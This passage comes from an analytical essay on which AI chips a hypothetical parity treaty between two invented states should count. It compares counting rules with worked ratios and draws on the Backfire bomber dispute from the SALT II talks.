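| Government and frontier training | 100 + 1,500 = 1,600 | 100 + 400 = 500 | 3.2 to 1 |
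| The same, with borderline chips at half weight | 1,600 + 3,400/2 = 3,300 | 500 + 500/2 = 750 | 4.4 to 1 |
| Government and frontier training, with borderline chips frozen outside the total | 1,600 | 500 | 3.2 to 1 |

Counting borderline chips at half weight raises the ratio of A's total to B's from 3.2 to 4.4, because A's borderline total is 6.8 times B's. With a weight of *w*, the ratio is (1,600 + 3,400*w*) / (500 + 500*w*), so negotiators could get any result between 3.2 and 5.0 by choosing *w*.

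The ratio under the freeze also depends on the borderline chips keeping their present use. If each side converts 20 percent of them to frontier training, A gains 680,000 and B gains 100,000:

(1,600 + 680) / (500 + 100) = 2,280 / 600 = 3.8

### What an equal ceiling would cost

A does worst under an equal ceiling when the rule counts most of its chips. In the next table, the ceiling is B's present count, so B never has to give anything up.

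| Counting rule | Ceiling | What A must give up | Chips A has left (B has 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Government only | 100 | Nothing | 5,000 |
| Government and frontier training | 500 | 1,100, or reassign them | 3,900–5,000 |
| Half weight | 750 | 3,500–4,250 | 750–1,500 |
| Growth freeze | 500 | 1,100 | 3,900 |

A would favour counting only government chips, and B would favour counting everything. A's second choice would be the rule that also counts frontier training chips, because A could comply by moving 1.1 million training chips into consumer service without scrapping any.

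The level of the ceiling also matters. If the states set it at A's 5 million, neither would have to cut, and B would be allowed another 4 million chips, though it might be unable to make or buy them. A could probably accept the all-chips rule then. Pentagon officials saw some value in a high, equal ceiling. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *SALT Options Paper* (1976) described the equality agreed at Vladivostok as a useful precedent for later cuts, even though it was "established at very high levels".

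A fixed ratio would reverse the two states' preferences. If the agreement preserved the existing ratio, A would want the count to show 5 to 1, since it could then add five chips for each one B added. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* makes a similar case to A's. It estimates that the US has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China, criticises American export rules for not protecting that lead, and favours managing the ratio through the volume of chip sales. In the invented inventory, selling B 500,000 chips would cut the ratio of A's chips to B's from 5.0 to 3.3. But a seller can control the ratio this way only while the buyer has few other suppliers.

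### Counting every chip

When every chip counts the same, an owner gains nothing by lying about what a chip is used for. Scher and colleagues define "AI chips" this way in their draft treaty, including hardware for both training and inference. An owner can still hide chips or keep them abroad, so inspectors would need a complete register and some way to find hidden sites.

Chips abroad can change the ratio even if nobody cheats. Suppose A's firms own another 500,000 in third countries and B's firms rent 250,000 there. Counting A's by ownership and B's by use gives:

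(5,000 + 500) / (1,000 + 250) = 5,500 / 1,250 = 4.4

Counting chips by location would leave the ratio at 5.0, and counting by ownership would raise it to 5.5. If B's firms rent their 250,000 chips from A's firms, the mixed rule counts those chips twice, and counting by use gives 5,250 / 1,250, or 4.2. If both states faced the same ceiling, B would argue for counting by ownership and A for counting by use.

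An ownership test would also have to cover companies such as AI XPV Platform, which exists for a single deal. It borrows money to buy racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, according to Epoch AI's *Will Financing Bottleneck AI Compute*.

Limits on where firms put their chips would make the overseas count easier. The US "AI diffusion rule" of 2025, which the Trump administration rescinded, required American companies with a blanket approval to keep at least half of their computing power at home and no more than 7 percent in any one country of a middle group, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. If A's private owners were a single firm with 5.3 million chips, the 7 percent cap would be 371,000 chips, so the firm would have to spread its 500,000 overseas chips over at least two such countries.

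The all-chips rule resembles the Pentagon's Option IV, which counted the Backfire within the 2,400 limit. The options paper lists "probably unacceptable to Soviets" among that option's drawbacks. In the compute example, A owns most of the borderline items, so A is in the Soviet position and would be the one to refuse.

### Counting only government chips

A government-only count is easy to accept because neither state has to change anything, but a government can easily evade it by renting chips instead of owning them. If A's armed forces rented a tenth of the general cloud, the government could use 230,000 chips and still report 100,000.

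Inspectors would therefore have to check private contracts and find out who really benefits from the work. American officials already face a similar problem when exporters certify that a Chinese buyer has no military users. CNAS (2026) warns that once chips are inside China, one buyer can easily pass them to another.

A small total is also very sensitive to error. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state conceals its facilities, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A secret government site of 100,000 would give B twice A's total under this rule. Under the all-chips rule, the same site would only reduce A's total from 5.0 times B's to 4.5 times.

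B would probably want something in return for leaving A's commercial chips out. The Pentagon's Option V was a similar trade. The Backfire would have stayed outside the total if the Soviets froze deployment of their new heavy missiles and accepted the aim of phasing out all heavy missiles in the next round of talks. The United States had no heavy missiles, while the Soviets were allowed more than 300. The Pentagon considered the trade "probably non-negotiable", at least in a short negotiation. B might ask for the right to buy A's best chips, which A could find just as hard to accept.

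An exclusion might also be hard to undo. Croker concluded in 1980 that Washington, having conceded that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber, would find it very difficult to reverse that position in later talks.

### Adding frontier training

Existing compute thresholds also focus on training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews them and finds none that attaches an obligation to inference. A parity count with the same focus would give both states a reason to report training chips as serving chips, so inspectors would have to know what each large cluster was doing at all times.

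Company records suggest how hard that would be. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes an Anthropic filing that describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. By Gan's reading of the accounts, serving paying customers took at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. If the true shares were near those limits, paying customers' share fell by about 11 percentage points within a year. The figures measure spending rather than chips, and some of the remaining spending went to free users, so they don't show how much went into training.

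A contract can also change a cluster's category. In a May 2026 disclosure quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX said it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II while renting Anthropic capacity there and at its older Colossus site. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice. A chip that Anthropic rents to answer customers' questions would not count, but it would if SpaceX took it back to train Grok.

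A state could also get a stronger model while staying under the limit. *Beyond Training* cites four ways to do this from Pistillo and Villalobos, including reusing parts of existing models and running inference with far more computation than usual. Both would suit A, which has 3.4 million uncounted chips.

This rule is closest to the Pentagon's Option II, which set no numerical limit on the Backfire but restricted how the Soviets could equip and use it. The option banned upgrades, dedicated tankers, long-range missiles, and basing or training for strategic missions. For chips, the equivalent would be a ban on fast networks between groups of serving chips. The Pentagon accepted that the Soviets could still use the bomber against the United States under its restrictions. Similarly, A could still run research agents on a slow network.

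### Half weight and other formulas

Counting serving chips at half weight reduces the reward for false labels but doesn't remove it. If A reports 1 million training chips as serving chips, its total falls by 500,000 instead of 1 million. This rule would be B's second choice, after counting all chips. Inspectors would have a harder job because they would have to verify both the number of chips and their use. None of the Pentagon's five options used a fractional count, and the closest Backfire precedent is the three-fourths amendment that a Senate committee rejected in 1979.

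Few publications discuss weights for a national total. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the limits in eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of the proposals set numerical limits on the size of a training run or on computing speed, but none of these limits covers everything a state owns.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues for including inference in measures of capability, and suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. The formula was not meant for comparing national stocks of chips, but it would give a different answer from the half-weight rule. With equal weights, and with all the borderline chips treated as inference, A's lead would be √(3.2 × 6.8), or about 4.7 to 1. A state would then gain most by adding chips to its smaller pool, which would give it a new reason to relabel them.

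The diffusion rule came closer to a working ceiling. It allowed each middle-group country to import chips with a combined processing performance of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s, from 2025 to 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Chips below a performance threshold did not count, including the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China. In *Ban the H20*, Somala argues that American controls focused on training hardware and overlooked how much inference matters to AI progress. Under a treaty with the same gap, B could buy any number of H20s without using its allowance.

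It might be better to base a discount on something inspectors can test. Scher and colleagues' draft treats chips as one cluster if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total. Two states could use that threshold and reserve the half weight for groups with slower links. Scher and Thiergart describe a stricter possibility, in which chips run only code that an international authority has approved, such as a named model on a named type of server. That restriction would be a much stronger reason for a low weight than an owner's promise to serve customers.

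### A separate freeze

The growth freeze resembles Option III, which allowed the Soviets 300 Backfires outside the total. The Pentagon objected that this would raise the effective Soviet ceiling to 2,700. In the compute example, adding the frozen chips raises an equal ceiling of 500,000 government and training chips to an effective ceiling of 3.9 million for A and 1 million for B.

B might still prefer the freeze to a rule that ignores borderline chips, because A could no longer move its 1.1 million surplus training chips into consumer service. But B would lose the chance to catch up. Suppose that, without a freeze, A's borderline chips doubled and B's tripled. The ratio of A's borderline chips to B's would fall from 6.8 to 4.5, while the gap would grow from 2.9 million to 5.3 million. A would want the freeze if it cared about the ratio, and B might want it if it cared about the gap.

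Both states would want to install as many chips as possible before the freeze began. Afterwards, they could secretly switch frozen chips to training or replace old chips with faster ones. Inspectors would therefore need an agreed starting inventory as well as regular checks on use. Replacement is the easier loophole to exploit. If the freeze applied to the number of chips, A could swap 3.4 million H100s for the same number of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, and have 8.5 million H100-equivalents. The states would have to freeze computing power instead, so that A had to retire five H100s for every two Blackwells it installed.

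Washington's February 1976 proposal to freeze Backfire production was looser, because it would have let the fleet keep growing at the current rate. Under a similar rule for chips, A could keep installing a million a year if that was its current rate.

The states could also agree on a schedule of rising limits. The diffusion rule let an approved company from a middle-group country buy up to 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027, according to Steptoe. American officials chose these limits to keep those countries at least a year behind the frontier. A and B would have to negotiate their schedule without knowing how fast the next generation of chips would be.

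Another approach would require a minimum share for civilian use. Gan cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a research group, for minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. That proposal is about pacing AI development, not parity between states, and a minimum civilian share would work against the smaller state here. A uses 66 percent of its chips for consumers and general cloud customers, while B uses 45 percent. If the minimum were 60 percent, A would not have to change anything, but B would have to move 150,000 chips out of other uses.

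### Where the Backfire comparison fails

American satellites had some chance of spotting the tankers and equipment that would have extended the Backfire's reach, but satellites cannot detect an operator loading new software onto serving chips. Converting chips could also have a much larger effect than extending the bomber's reach. If B secretly converted all its borderline chips while A kept to the rules, A's lead in government and training chips would fall from 3.2 to 1.6. If A converted a fifth of its borderline chips and B converted none, A's lead would rise to 4.6. Each state therefore has reason to fear being the only one that complies.

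The Soviet government also owned every Backfire and could decide alone how many to give up. In the example, 4.8 million of A's 5 million chips are in uses that private companies dominate in the United States. To meet a ceiling of 1 million, A's government would have to decide which companies would lose chips and probably compensate them. Companies also move chips between uses for ordinary commercial reasons, so a sudden shift towards training would be weaker evidence of a hostile plan than a squadron of Backfires moving to the Arctic. But companies can't always move chips easily. According to Gan, Anthropic warns investors that it could be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that no longer suits its needs.

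The Backfire stayed in production for more than twenty years, so an agreed number of aircraft kept roughly the same meaning. Companies replace AI chips within years, and researchers keep finding ways to do more with the chips they have. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that limiting either total computation or hardware alone is unlikely to slow progress in algorithms dramatically. Researchers with limited hardware could run it for longer. Even if A and B each reached 1 million H100-equivalents, one could pull ahead the following year with a better training method.
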